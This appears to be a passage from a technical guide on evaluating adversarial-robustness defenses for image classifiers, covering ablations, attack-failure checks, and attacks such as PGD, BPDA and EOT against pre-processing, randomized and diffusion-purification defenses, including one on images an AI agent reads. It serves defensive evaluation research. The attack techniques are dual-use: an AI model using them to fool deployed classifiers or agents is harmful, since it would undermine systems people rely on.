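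Adversarial training adds 30 points of accuracy to the encoded model under both attacks (80 − 50 under LS-PGA and 30 − 0 under BPDA). LS-PGA overestimated the encoded model's accuracy by at least 50 points both with and without adversarial training, so the errors cancelled in the subtraction. They did not cancel in the comparison between a model with the encoding and one without it. An ablation that uses a weak attack can therefore give a roughly correct estimate of one component's contribution and a badly wrong estimate of another's.

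The 20-point loss does not isolate the effect of the encoding either. The combined model had trained on examples from LS-PGA, which Athalye and colleagues say is why it could not adapt to their stronger attack. The encoding had weakened the adversarial training used with it, as components of some other defenses do. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to retrain the encoded model on examples made with BPDA.

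The designers' own results showed that LS-PGA was too weak before anyone had written a better attack. LS-PGA, with full knowledge of the defense, left the combined defense at 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced it to 67%. An attacker with full knowledge can always submit those same transferred images, so the true robust accuracy could not be above 67%, and LS-PGA missed successful attacks on at least 13% of the images.

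### Checks to run on each variant

An attack that works on one variant may fail on another, so the evaluator has to check it on each one. Most of the useful checks come from the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues.

The evaluator doubles the number of attack steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not converged. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though an evaluation of one other defense needed a million. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated an ensemble whose designers had used 10 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 48% with 10 steps and 0% with 100. The evaluator should also vary the step size and try about ten random starting points.

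Attack success should rise with the perturbation limit $\epsilon$, and accuracy should eventually fall to the level of guessing. With a limit of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. If a variant's measured accuracy stays above guessing at that limit, the attack is failing. Plotting accuracy against $\epsilon$ for every variant makes such failures easy to see.

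**Gradient-free attacks** use only the model's outputs, so they have less information than PGD and should succeed less often. If they succeed more often, the variant is probably masking gradients. The evaluator should compare the attacks image by image, because an average can hide images that only the gradient-free attack broke. Testing each image with 10,000 or more draws of random noise is a cruder version of the same check. These comparisons are less reassuring for randomized variants, which also defeat most gradient-free attacks.

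**Attacking the model with all defense components removed.** Most ablations already include this variant as the base model. PGD should reduce an ordinary undefended classifier's accuracy to about 0%. Even if it does, the attack may stop working as soon as one component is restored, so it is best to add the components back one at a time and repeat the other checks at each stage.

### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

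All of these checks look for symptoms of a weak attack. The guidelines also suggest running a new attack on models built to be vulnerable, where the right answer is known. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into a standard procedure, the binarization test. For each test image, the evaluator does the following:

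1. Draw random perturbed copies of the image, some well inside the perturbation limit and some exactly at it.
2. Pass them through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that answers 0 for the original and the inner copies and 1 for the copies at the limit. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new two-class model.

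Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example for the original image, so a competent attack should find one. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original evaluations of eleven of them failed, including the one for thermometer encoding.

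Two of the eleven defenses had no published break at the time, and the original attack on one of them scored 0.04. The researchers found in the code that some layers were still updating their statistics during the attack, so the model kept changing. They froze those layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

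The other was a detector, which needs two versions of the test. The attack has to find planted images that the detector accepts in one version and rejects in the inverted version. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version, and the original attack scored only 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that also tried to avoid detection scored 0.99 and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%. In an ablation, an attack that ignores the detector would make the detector look extremely valuable.

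The evaluator has to choose how hard the test is. If the planted examples fill much of the allowed region, even random noise finds one. For one defense, three attacks left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. When the researchers made the test harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted examples, the two weaker attacks' test scores fell, while the strongest attack's score stayed at 1.0. They advise starting with the hardest setting, easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, and then comparing the attack with random sampling that uses about as many queries. If random sampling does nearly as well, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong.

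This was the problem with one of the two flawed evaluations that passed. Random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder. The other evaluation used a sound attack but pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it corrected the model's mistake on some misclassified images. The test cannot detect this error because its two-class model always classifies the original image correctly.

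An attack can fail the test even if the accuracy it measures is close to the truth. Four of the improved attacks failed, although they had already broken the defenses they targeted. The test also replaces the last layer, which removes any component there unless the evaluator rebuilds it. Zimmermann and colleagues rebuilt such components for an ensemble and for a classifier that picks the nearest of several fixed points. They warn that rebuilding may be impossible for generative classifiers like the one Tramèr and his co-authors analyzed.

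In an ablation, the evaluator can run the test on every variant. If the attack scores 1.0 without a component and 0.3 with it, the component's measured contribution is probably at least partly due to attack error.

### Signs of failure during the attack

Pintor and colleagues instead monitor the attack while it runs. They define six indicators, each with a usual remedy:

| Problem | How to detect it | Remedy |
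|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at random points very near the input | EOT |
| Discarded success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in loss | More steps or larger ones |
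| Failed transfer | The image fools the model used to make it but not the target | Include the missing component in the attack |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even without a perturbation limit | Change the loss |

Because of a programming error, an attack can find an adversarial example and then discard it. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries of the time. It matters for ablations because it is more likely to occur on some variants than others. In the original evaluation of a network with a very noisy loss, it affected 23% of the images. After the researchers fixed the error, averaged the gradient over random perturbations and ran more steps, accuracy under attack fell from 67% to 9%. Two automated versions of PGD that adjust their own step size had reduced it to 35% and 28%.

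The indicators correctly gave no warning for an undefended model with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%. On each of six recent defenses, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, the unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images tried. Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable, but the indicator doesn't show how far a better attack would lower the accuracy. They also warn that a model can trigger none of the six indicators and still not be robust, just as a program can pass its tests and still have bugs.

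Ablations often take a shortcut by making one set of adversarial images on the base model and reusing it for every variant. The failed-transfer indicator detects this. Pintor and colleagues tested a defense that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Adversarial images made without the compression step left accuracy between 51% and 74%, depending on the attack. An attack that approximated both the compression and another difficult layer reduced accuracy to about 1%.

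### Two ablations that defenders published

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, the 2025 paper on spotting product defects, takes this shortcut. Its defense combines PatchShift, which scores several randomly shifted copies of a photograph and takes the median, with FeaturePurifier, a small network meant to restore disturbed image features to their clean values. The detector compares features with stored examples, which gives unstable gradients, so the attack runs 20 steps of PGD through a second small network trained to imitate the detector's scores. This attack passes through neither PatchShift nor FeaturePurifier.

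The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a defective product higher than a sound one. Guessing gives 50%. On MVTec-AD, one of the paper's datasets, the attack lowered the undefended detector's AUROC to 25.8%. AUROC was 53.7% with PatchShift alone, 78.4% with FeaturePurifier alone, and 76.2% with both. These numbers measure how well each component resists images made for the undefended detector.

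They probably also favour FeaturePurifier, which was trained partly on examples from a 10-step version of the same attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defense with the attack used to train it, because the defense may have overfitted to that attack.

The paper includes an adaptive attack that uses EOT for the random shifts, BPDA for the shift operation and the real gradient of FeaturePurifier. On MVTec-AD, it lowered the full defense's score from 76.2% to 67.1%. On another dataset, VisA, the defense scored 62.5% under the adaptive attack and 61.8% under the simpler one. An attack with more knowledge of the defense should do at least as well, so the adaptive attack may not have worked properly on VisA, which weakens the paper's conclusion that gradient masking was ruled out. The ablation table has no adaptive results for either component alone, although the variant with only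 FeaturePurifier would have been easy to attack this way, since it has no random shifts and its gradient is available.

*A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) ablated its defense more carefully, retraining each variant and adapting the attacks to it. The defense's encoder splits an image into small patches and represents each by many coefficients. It keeps the 50 largest, drops 95% of those at random, and quantizes the rest to little more than their signs.

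The paper used two main attacks. One was white-box, with a smooth stand-in for the quantization in the backward pass. The other was a transfer attack from models with the same kind of encoder but a decoder trained to reproduce the original image. The paper made examples on several ablated versions of those models, tried them on every variant and reported the lowest accuracy. CIFAR-10 accuracies were as follows:

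| Variant | Clean | White-box | Transfer | Lower of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full defense | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% | 39.53% |
| Without quantization | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% | 37.95% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% | 34.68% |
| Without selecting the largest coefficients | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% | 23.35% |

Under the white-box attack alone, quantization appears to add 22.8 points to robust accuracy, random dropping to reduce it by 15.3, and selecting the largest coefficients to add 37.9. Both attacks give upper bounds on a variant's robust accuracy, so the lower figure in each row is always the better estimate. Using the lower figures, quantization adds only 1.6 points, random dropping adds 4.9, and selecting the largest coefficients adds 16.2.

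The variant without random dropping should have raised suspicion. Removing randomness normally makes a defense easier to attack, but the white-box attack left this variant's accuracy within half a point of its clean accuracy. The transfer attack showed that adversarial examples still existed.

The paper concludes that every component improves robustness, but the 1.6-point difference for quantization is too small to support this firmly, because random variation between training runs could produce it. It is still a better ablation than most, because readers can see both attacks and how their results differ. For most variants, the strongest transferred examples came from a model without quantization. Besides attacking each variant directly, an evaluator can save the adversarial images made on it and try them on all the others, which takes little extra work.

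### What a published ablation should report

Each variant should have its own accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks, counted image by image. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ and $n$ images, this is

$$A_{\min}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\,\mathbf{1}\{f_S(a(x_j)) = y_j\},$$

where $f_S$ is the variant and $a(x_j)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces. An image counts as safe only if it survives every attack. Suppose that two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but fail on different images, and only 45% of the images survive both. The variant's robust accuracy is then at most 45%, although neither attack alone shows this.

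Along with that figure and its margin of error, the paper should give the following for every variant:

- The components present, how the evaluator removed the others, and whether the model was retrained. If it was adversarially trained, the attack used in training belongs here too.
- Accuracy on clean images.
- The attacks, with their loss, number and size of steps, restarts, random draws and any backward-pass stand-ins. Carlini and colleagues prefer a few different attacks, each carefully tuned, to a long table of similar ones.
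- The results of the checks, especially what happened with twice as many steps, with a very large perturbation limit and with a gradient-free attack.
- Which adversarial images came from another variant, and which from an attack on the variant itself.

Using identical attack settings for every variant favours the components that interfere most with those settings. The evaluator should tune the attack separately for each variant until further tuning stops lowering that variant's accuracy, and report how much tuning each one needed. If a variant still fails a check, the evaluator should keep its accuracy in the table as an upper bound, but should not subtract it from another variant's accuracy to claim a component's contribution.

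## Testing pre-processing and randomness

A pre-processing step changes an input before it reaches the classifier, for example by filtering or compressing an image. Designers hope this will erase the attacker's perturbation. Many of these steps are also random, so the evaluator must find out whether any robustness comes from the change itself or from the attacker's inability to predict it.

### Three attacks on a pre-processing step

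Call the classifier $f$ and the step $g$, so that the full defense computes $f(g(x))$. The evaluator runs three attacks:

1. Attack $f$ alone, on images that have not passed through $g$.
2. Attack $f(g(x))$ with the real gradient of $g$, if it has a usable one.
3. Attack $f(g(x))$ with BPDA, using a stand-in for the gradient of $g$.

If $g$ is random, the attacks on $f(g(x))$ also need EOT. Both attacks target the full defense, so an image counts as a failure of the defense if either succeeds.

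| $f$ alone | $f(g(x))$, real gradient | $f(g(x))$, stand-in gradient | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to about 0% | Falls to about 0% | Not needed | The step adds no robustness |
| Falls to about 0% | Stays high, or no gradient exists | Falls to about 0% | The step only obstructed the gradient |
| Falls to about 0% | Stays high | Stays high | The step protects the classifier, or both attacks are too weak |
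| Stays well above 0% | Any result | Any result | Some robustness is in the classifier's weights, or the attack on $f$ is faulty |

The choice of gradient depends on whether the step is random, non-differentiable, or both. An ICLR 2018 paper proposed five image transformations as defenses, which Athalye and colleagues attacked. Cropping and rescaling the image is random but differentiable, so they used EOT. Reducing the number of colours and compressing the image as a JPEG are not differentiable, so they used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in. The other two transformations were both random and non-differentiable, so they used BPDA and EOT together. One of these dropped random pixels and smoothed over the gaps, and the other rebuilt the image from small patches of clean images. Accuracy with the strongest of the five defenses fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation limit its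 designers had considered.

### Steps that add little or nothing

The robust sparse Fourier transform, a 2018 defense, matches the first row of the table. It is meant to stop attackers who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount (an $\ell_0$ limit). The defense breaks an image into frequencies, keeps only the largest coefficients and rebuilds the image from them. Its designers trained the classifier on these rebuilt images.

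They tested the defense with adversarial images made against the undefended classifier and found that the compression repaired most of them. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed. Tramèr and colleagues thought this unlikely, because earlier work had shown that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit.

Every operation in the compression was already differentiable, so an existing $\ell_0$ attack could run through the whole defense without any stand-in. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model in earlier work, so the compression had protected the classifier only against attackers who ignored it.

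Tramèr and colleagues leave as an exercise whether rounding the output of the compression would make the defense harder to break. As in the earlier examples, rounding would probably hide the gradient and add almost no true robustness, which would move the defense to the second row of the table.

PixelDefend, another 2018 defense, nearly fits the second row. It uses a PixelCNN, a neural network that estimates how probable an image is, to search near the input for a more probable image. Its designers reasoned that adversarial examples are improbable images, so the search should lead away from them. The real gradient shrinks towards zero as it passes through a long chain of network evaluations. The designers dismissed attacks on the whole defense as impractical because of this shrinkage and the computation required, and claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031.

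Athalye and colleagues replaced PixelDefend's search with the identity function in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%. They used PixelCNN++, a closely related network, because a trained copy was available. When they placed PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone. A designer who reported only the combined result could have credited PixelDefend with robustness that came entirely from adversarial training.

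Defense-GAN has a similar design, but its result was less clear. It replaces an image of a digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect version of this step would return them unchanged, so the defense would have 0% robust accuracy. The real step searches by gradient descent and doesn't always find the closest image, so it altered many of the adversarial examples. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore seems to depend on errors in the search, not on the principle behind the defense. Replacing a step with an ideal version can reveal that kind of dependence, even if nobody can build the ideal version.

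### ME-Net

ME-Net, a defense published in 2019, has a pre-processing step that is random, non-differentiable and used in training. The step masks an image by deleting each pixel value with a fixed probability, then fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which fits a simple pattern of rows and columns to the remaining values. The designers made several masked and reconstructed copies of each training image and trained an ordinary classifier on them. When the model runs, it draws one random mask, reconstructs the image and classifies the result. In a second version, the designers added adversarial training.

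Attackers had already broken similar defenses, but ME-Net's designers had tested it against a wide range of attacks and concluded that it was sound. Tramèr and colleagues chose it partly to find out why those attacks had failed. The designers had restarted their attack from several random points, but each step used the gradient for a single mask. They had also written two adaptive attacks. Both did much worse than PGD with BPDA, so they were poorly suited to the defense.

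The re-evaluation used the designers' own models on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD and BPDA, one mask per step | 35% | 50% |
| PGD and BPDA, with EOT over 40 masks per step | 15% | 32% |

The 200-step attack with one mask reproduced the designers' results. Averaging over 40 masks lowered accuracy by 20 points for one model and 18 for the other. The original robustness figures were therefore too high by at least that much, because the random masks had weakened the attack.

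Adding ME-Net to adversarial training lowers accuracy by at least 8 points under the stronger attack, although it raises accuracy by up to 10 points under the one-mask attack. Adversarial training alone keeps over 40% accuracy on the same architecture. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net should have been the stronger defense. As with thermometer encoding, it probably fell short because the attack used during training was too weak to find the worst perturbations.

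Tramèr and colleagues then asked why the ordinarily trained model still had 15% accuracy. The BPDA attack had approximated the whole pre-processing step as the identity function, which is reasonable only if the output resembles the input. They found that the reconstruction wasn't working on CIFAR-10, since its output was almost the same as the masked image. So they used the real gradient of the mask and kept that approximation only for the reconstruction. The attack did slightly worse, even though its gradients were more accurate. They also noticed that an unlucky mask could make the model misclassify an image even without an attack, which may make it harder to find perturbations that work reliably.

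The researchers found the answer when, while looking for bugs in their attack, they removed the step and attacked the classifier alone. They could not push its accuracy below 10%. Random guessing among ten classes also gives 10%, but an attacker who knows the correct label can normally reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to about 0%. The classifier's gradients were also easy for people to interpret, a property researchers had previously seen in adversarially trained models.

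Nobody had trained this classifier on adversarial examples, so training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made its weights somewhat robust. This result supports part of the designers' original idea. It also helped Tramèr and colleagues decide when to stop looking for stronger attacks, because they judged that none was likely to do much better than theirs against the full defense.

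The size of each part's contribution is still uncertain. Removing the step lowered measured accuracy from 15% to about 10%, which suggests that it contributes 5 points at inference. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the true contribution could be anywhere from −10 to +15 points, and a stronger attack might still break the classifier without the step. To separate the step's effect during training from its effect at inference, an evaluator could put it in front of a classifier trained on ordinary images. That variant's clean accuracy would probably be lower, because the classifier would not have been trained on masked images.

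ME-Net's designers offered another reconstruction method, nuclear-norm minimisation, which takes about a second per image. Tramèr and colleagues trained an ordinary model with it and ran the same attack unchanged. Accuracy was 13%, so changing the reconstruction method made little difference. They did not test an adversarially trained version, because training one would have taken about ten years of processor time.

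### Removing the randomness and restoring it

The effect of averaging over ME-Net's masks shows that randomness can hide a large attack error. The evaluator can look for such an error more systematically by removing the randomness and then restoring it in stages:

1. Fix every random choice to one value, usually by fixing the seed. Check that clean accuracy hasn't changed, then attack. If the attack fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it.
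2. Let the defense choose from a few fixed draws, and average the gradient over all of them.
3. Restore the full randomness and take new draws at every attack step. Double the number of draws per step until accuracy stops falling.
4. Test the finished adversarial examples on draws that the attack did not use.

If a defense is random in several places, the evaluator restores one source of randomness at a time. If the attack succeeds with a fixed seed, but accuracy rises when the randomness returns and stays high however many draws the attacker averages, the randomness is probably making the attack harder. The evaluator still has to determine whether a better attack could overcome it.

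The fixed-seed stage can expose faults that averaging would not repair. Stochastic activation pruning, a 2018 defense, randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Its gradient calculation divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode. Fixing the seed would not have removed this fault. After Athalye and colleagues repaired it and averaged gradients over ten draws, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% under attacks with perturbations limited to 0.031.

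Testing a randomized defense on only a few fixed random draws can overestimate its robustness. Another 2018 defense randomly resizes the image and pads it with zeros. Its designers attacked it using a small set of fixed resizing patterns and measured 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the designers' attack had overfitted to its small set of patterns, and they reduced accuracy to 0% by drawing new patterns at every step of the attack.

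The evaluator also needs a rule for counting success, since a random model can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. For random resizing, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy still fell to 0%. A looser rule can make an attack look strong when the model is just unreliable. If a model misclassifies a clean image 5% of the time, submitting it 50 times gives a $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$ chance of at least one error. The evaluator should use the same rule for every variant and apply it to clean images too.

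### Mixup inference

Mixup inference, a defense from 2020, blends each input with other images before classifying it:

$$\tilde{x}_k = 0.6\,x + 0.4\,s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is a randomly chosen image. In the version that its designers recommended for evaluation, $s_k$ comes from images with a different predicted label, and the model averages its output scores over 15 blends. Blending reduces a perturbation of 8 brightness levels to 4.8, though it weakens the original image by the same factor. The designers also hoped that a perturbation built for one image would stop working after such a large shift.

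The defense's developers applied it to a model with 42.5% robust accuracy. Accuracy was 63.4% under an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% under their adaptive attack, so blending seemed to add about 15 points. Tramèr and colleagues found in the code that the adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. Averaging several failed perturbations is unlikely to produce a successful one. The appendix of the defense paper described a better method, averaging the gradient over many blends, but the code did not use it.

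They included the blending in the attack and took 50 steps of PGD, with new random images at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above that of the model without the defense. They thought more steps or repetitions would lower it further but did not try them, because the blending made the attack slow. They didn't need EOT because the defense already averages over 15 random blends, so each gradient is an average too.

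### Random defenses that fall to ordinary attacks

Attacks on random defenses sometimes don't need averaging (EOT). In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated published attacks on these defenses with EOT switched off, changing only settings such as the step size and the number of steps.

| Defense | With EOT: gradients computed | Success | Without EOT: gradients computed | Success |
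|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

They broke two other defenses the same way, with success rates of 98.4% and 96.1%. An ordinary attack with many small steps gets a different random draw at each step, so the effects of the draws partly cancel out. These defenses weren't random enough to prevent that.

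If both EOT and ordinary PGD break a defense, its randomness was contributing very little, so EOT's success alone doesn't show that the randomness had been protecting it. Gao and colleagues recommend tuning standard attacks before trying more complicated ones. They also compare attacks by the total number of gradients, which is the number of steps times the number of draws per step. If attacks were compared by steps alone, EOT with ten draws would get ten times as much computation as PGD.

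EOT helped when the randomness was stronger. Against a defense that adds a large amount of random noise to ImageNet photographs, EOT with 100 steps and ten draws per step reached the attacker's chosen class 40.3% of the time. PGD with 1,000 steps and one draw per step, which uses the same number of gradients, reached it 34.8% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also found that strongly random defenses lose robustness as the classifier adapts to them. They tested BaRT, which applies several randomly chosen transformations to each image. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

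They explain this with a simplified model in which each input is a single number. One class follows a bell curve centred on +1 and the other a bell curve centred on −1, and the classifier answers by sign. The defense adds a random number with an average of 1. Designers can then adjust the classifier to allow for this shift, and can finally take a majority vote over many draws. For a perturbation limit of 0.5 and noise with a variance of 1, their formulas give these values:

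| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy among inputs first classified correctly | Robust accuracy among all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, adjusted classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Random shift, adjusted classifier, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness only on inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack. By that measure, the random shift makes the classifier more robust, but the advantage disappears as clean accuracy recovers. Measured over all inputs, the shift makes the classifier less robust because it causes so many errors even without an attack. This reversal is another reason to count all images. An ablation of a random defense should also include the classifier before and after fine-tuning.

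### Diffusion-based purification

Much of the recent dispute about pre-processing concerns diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to remove noise from images. In 2022 Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and then has a diffusion model remove it. The noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

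where $\bar\alpha_t$ decreases as $t$ grows, so the image fades and the noise $\varepsilon$ takes over. DiffPure stops a tenth of the way to pure noise. The model then removes the noise in many small steps. In the usual version, DDPM, each of these steps also adds a little new noise. In a variant called DDIM, the removal is deterministic.

Testing the classifier alone gives a clear result here, unlike with ME-Net. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy fell from 95.12% on clean images to 0% under PGD. Any robustness in the full defense must therefore come from the purification. Nie and colleagues proposed that the added noise drowns out the perturbation and the diffusion model then recovers something close to the clean image.

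The degree of DiffPure's robustness has also been disputed. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, trace the estimates for CIFAR-10. The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% under AutoAttack, but two later evaluations gave 46.84% and 45.83%.

Part of the difference comes from how the attacks computed gradients. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the purification. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) explains that this method gives the exact gradient in theory, but in practice the result depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. It cites experiments by Lee and Kim (2023), who found that the method tends to overestimate robustness. Their alternative, the surrogate process, computes the gradient through a version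 of the purification with fewer, longer steps.

The number of attack steps and random draws matters too. Liu and colleagues attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 8/255:

| Purifier | 20 steps, 1 draw each | 20 steps, 10 draws each | 200 steps, 20 draws each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 69.04% | 55.96% | 48.93% |
| Smaller DDPM version | 60.25% | 47.27% | 41.02% |

Accuracy was still falling by 6 to 7 points at the largest setting, so these attacks may not have converged. On ImageNet, the same increase from 20 steps to 200 lowered accuracy from 46.92% to 35.31%.

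### Denoising or randomness

Liu and colleagues tested the explanation with a version of the fixed-seed test, in which they told the attacker which random numbers the purifier would use. They did this separately for the noise added at the start and the noise added during removal. If the initial noise were masking the perturbation, revealing it to the attacker should affect DDPM and DDIM similarly.

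DDIM lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise, its only source of randomness. DDPM kept a significant part of its robustness in the same test, and lost most of it only when the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising. Liu and colleagues conclude that these defenses work mainly by hiding the best direction of attack, and that the purification itself is weak. Yuezhang and Wei cite this work as finding that 16.8% robust accuracy remained when the attacker knew every random draw.

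Other evidence from the same paper is harder to interpret. Cutting DDPM's removal steps from 100 to 5 lowered robust accuracy from 47.27% to 21.78%. Liu and colleagues suggest that fewer steps mean less randomness. But clean accuracy also fell, from 85.94% to 49.51%, and they acknowledge that DDPM produces worse images when it skips steps, so much of the drop in robust accuracy may have nothing to do with the attack.

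Yuezhang and Wei found that DDPM purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from their clean originals, increasing the average distance from 1.077 to 3.641. This contradicts the idea that purification works by recovering the originals. Most of the movement was random, and they estimate that the purifier's own randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did.

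With the random draws fixed, Yuezhang and Wei also found that purification shrank a cluster of slightly different versions of one image from a radius of about 1.004 to 0.241. The perturbation shrinks with the cluster, even though the whole cluster moves. Models that compressed images more also kept more robustness when the draws were fixed. Yuezhang and Wei therefore treat this remaining robustness as genuine and attribute the rest to randomness that prevents the attacker from finding good gradients.

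Both papers attribute much of the measured robustness to randomness, but Liu and colleagues stress how little remains without it, while Yuezhang and Wei stress that the remainder is real and predictable. Based on the figures above, fixing the random draws lowers accuracy from about 47% to about 17%, so randomness would account for roughly 30 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different evaluations.

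It would be a mistake to treat all 30 points as attack error. Revealing the draws changes the threat model as well as the difficulty of the search. For one image, let $r$ stand for the random draws and $f_r$ for the defended classifier that uses them. Then

$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_r(x')=y\}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_{x'}\; \mathbf{1}\{f_r(x')=y\}\Big].$$

On the left, the attacker must choose one perturbation before the draw. On the right, the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each draw, so accuracy is the same or lower. For example, suppose the defense has two equally likely draws and the attacker has two possible perturbations, each of which works on a different draw. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, while one who doesn't succeeds only half the time, however accurate the gradients are.

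The 30 points therefore combine real protection against an attacker who can't predict the draws with error that a better attack would remove. Nobody has separated the two. Averaging over more draws estimates the average gradient more accurately, but that doesn't help if the average gradient is a poor guide to the best attack for each draw, which Liu and colleagues think is often the case. The real protection is also limited in practice, since an attacker could learn a predictable seed or submit the same image until a favourable draw comes up.

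Designers have used ideas from both sides of the dispute. *Purify++* (2023) treats the strength of the randomness as an adjustable constant and reports that choosing it well significantly improved purification. But a higher score could mean only that the randomness made the attack less effective. Liu and colleagues instead trained the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations. DiffPure's accuracy rose from 55.96% to 62.11% when the attacker didn't know the random draws, and the trained models they tested were also more accurate when the attacker knew every draw. The improvement with known draws is better evidence that the purification itself had become stronger.

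### The cost of a sufficiently strong attack

The dispute has lasted partly because computing the exact gradient takes so much memory and time. A standard calculation stores the results of every denoising step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that just five steps can take 25 GB of memory for a 2 GB model working on 256×256-pixel images. One of the larger tests by Liu and colleagues, on 1,024 ImageNet images, took about seven days on eight graphics cards. They count this computation as a burden on the attacker. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected that argument in 2018, on the grounds that taking ten times as long to attack does not make a defense more robust.

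Recent evaluations have made exact gradients more practical. *Keep It Real* (2025) first trained a separate network to imitate a diffusion purifier and used it as a BPDA stand-in, which took about 2,000 GPU hours. It then attacked a weaker purifier that had only nine steps, few enough to compute the whole gradient. Of 64 images classified correctly before the attack, 9 were still classified correctly afterward, for an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about 8.5 points either way, and the paper warns that some correctly classified images fail simply because the purifier's output varies.

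For longer purifiers, the attacker can save memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) uses this method to keep memory roughly constant for any number of purification steps, and combines it with PGD and EOT. It argues that results from approximate gradients may reflect the limits of the evaluation more than the strength of the defense. Some designers now choose purifiers that are easier to test. *NADD* (2026) uses a 38-step diffusion model that allows full gradients. It averages over 20 draws and uses the surrogate process where full gradients are impossible.

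An attack that uses exact gradients can still be too short. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web pages that an AI agent uses to make decisions. Its attack passes the gradient exactly through every denoising step. When the attack was extended to 180 steps on 20 pages, with an extra restart using another version of PGD, one purifier lost 2.5 points of accuracy and another lost 15. The size of the larger loss is uncertain, with an interval of 2.5 to 30 points, but the shorter attack had probably overestimated one purifier's robustness more than the other's. The paper also raised the perturbation limit to 128/255, at which accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. On ten pages, the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy. Unless guessing would do as well on those pages, the attack was still missing adversarial examples.

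## Testing detectors, scoring terms and combined defenses

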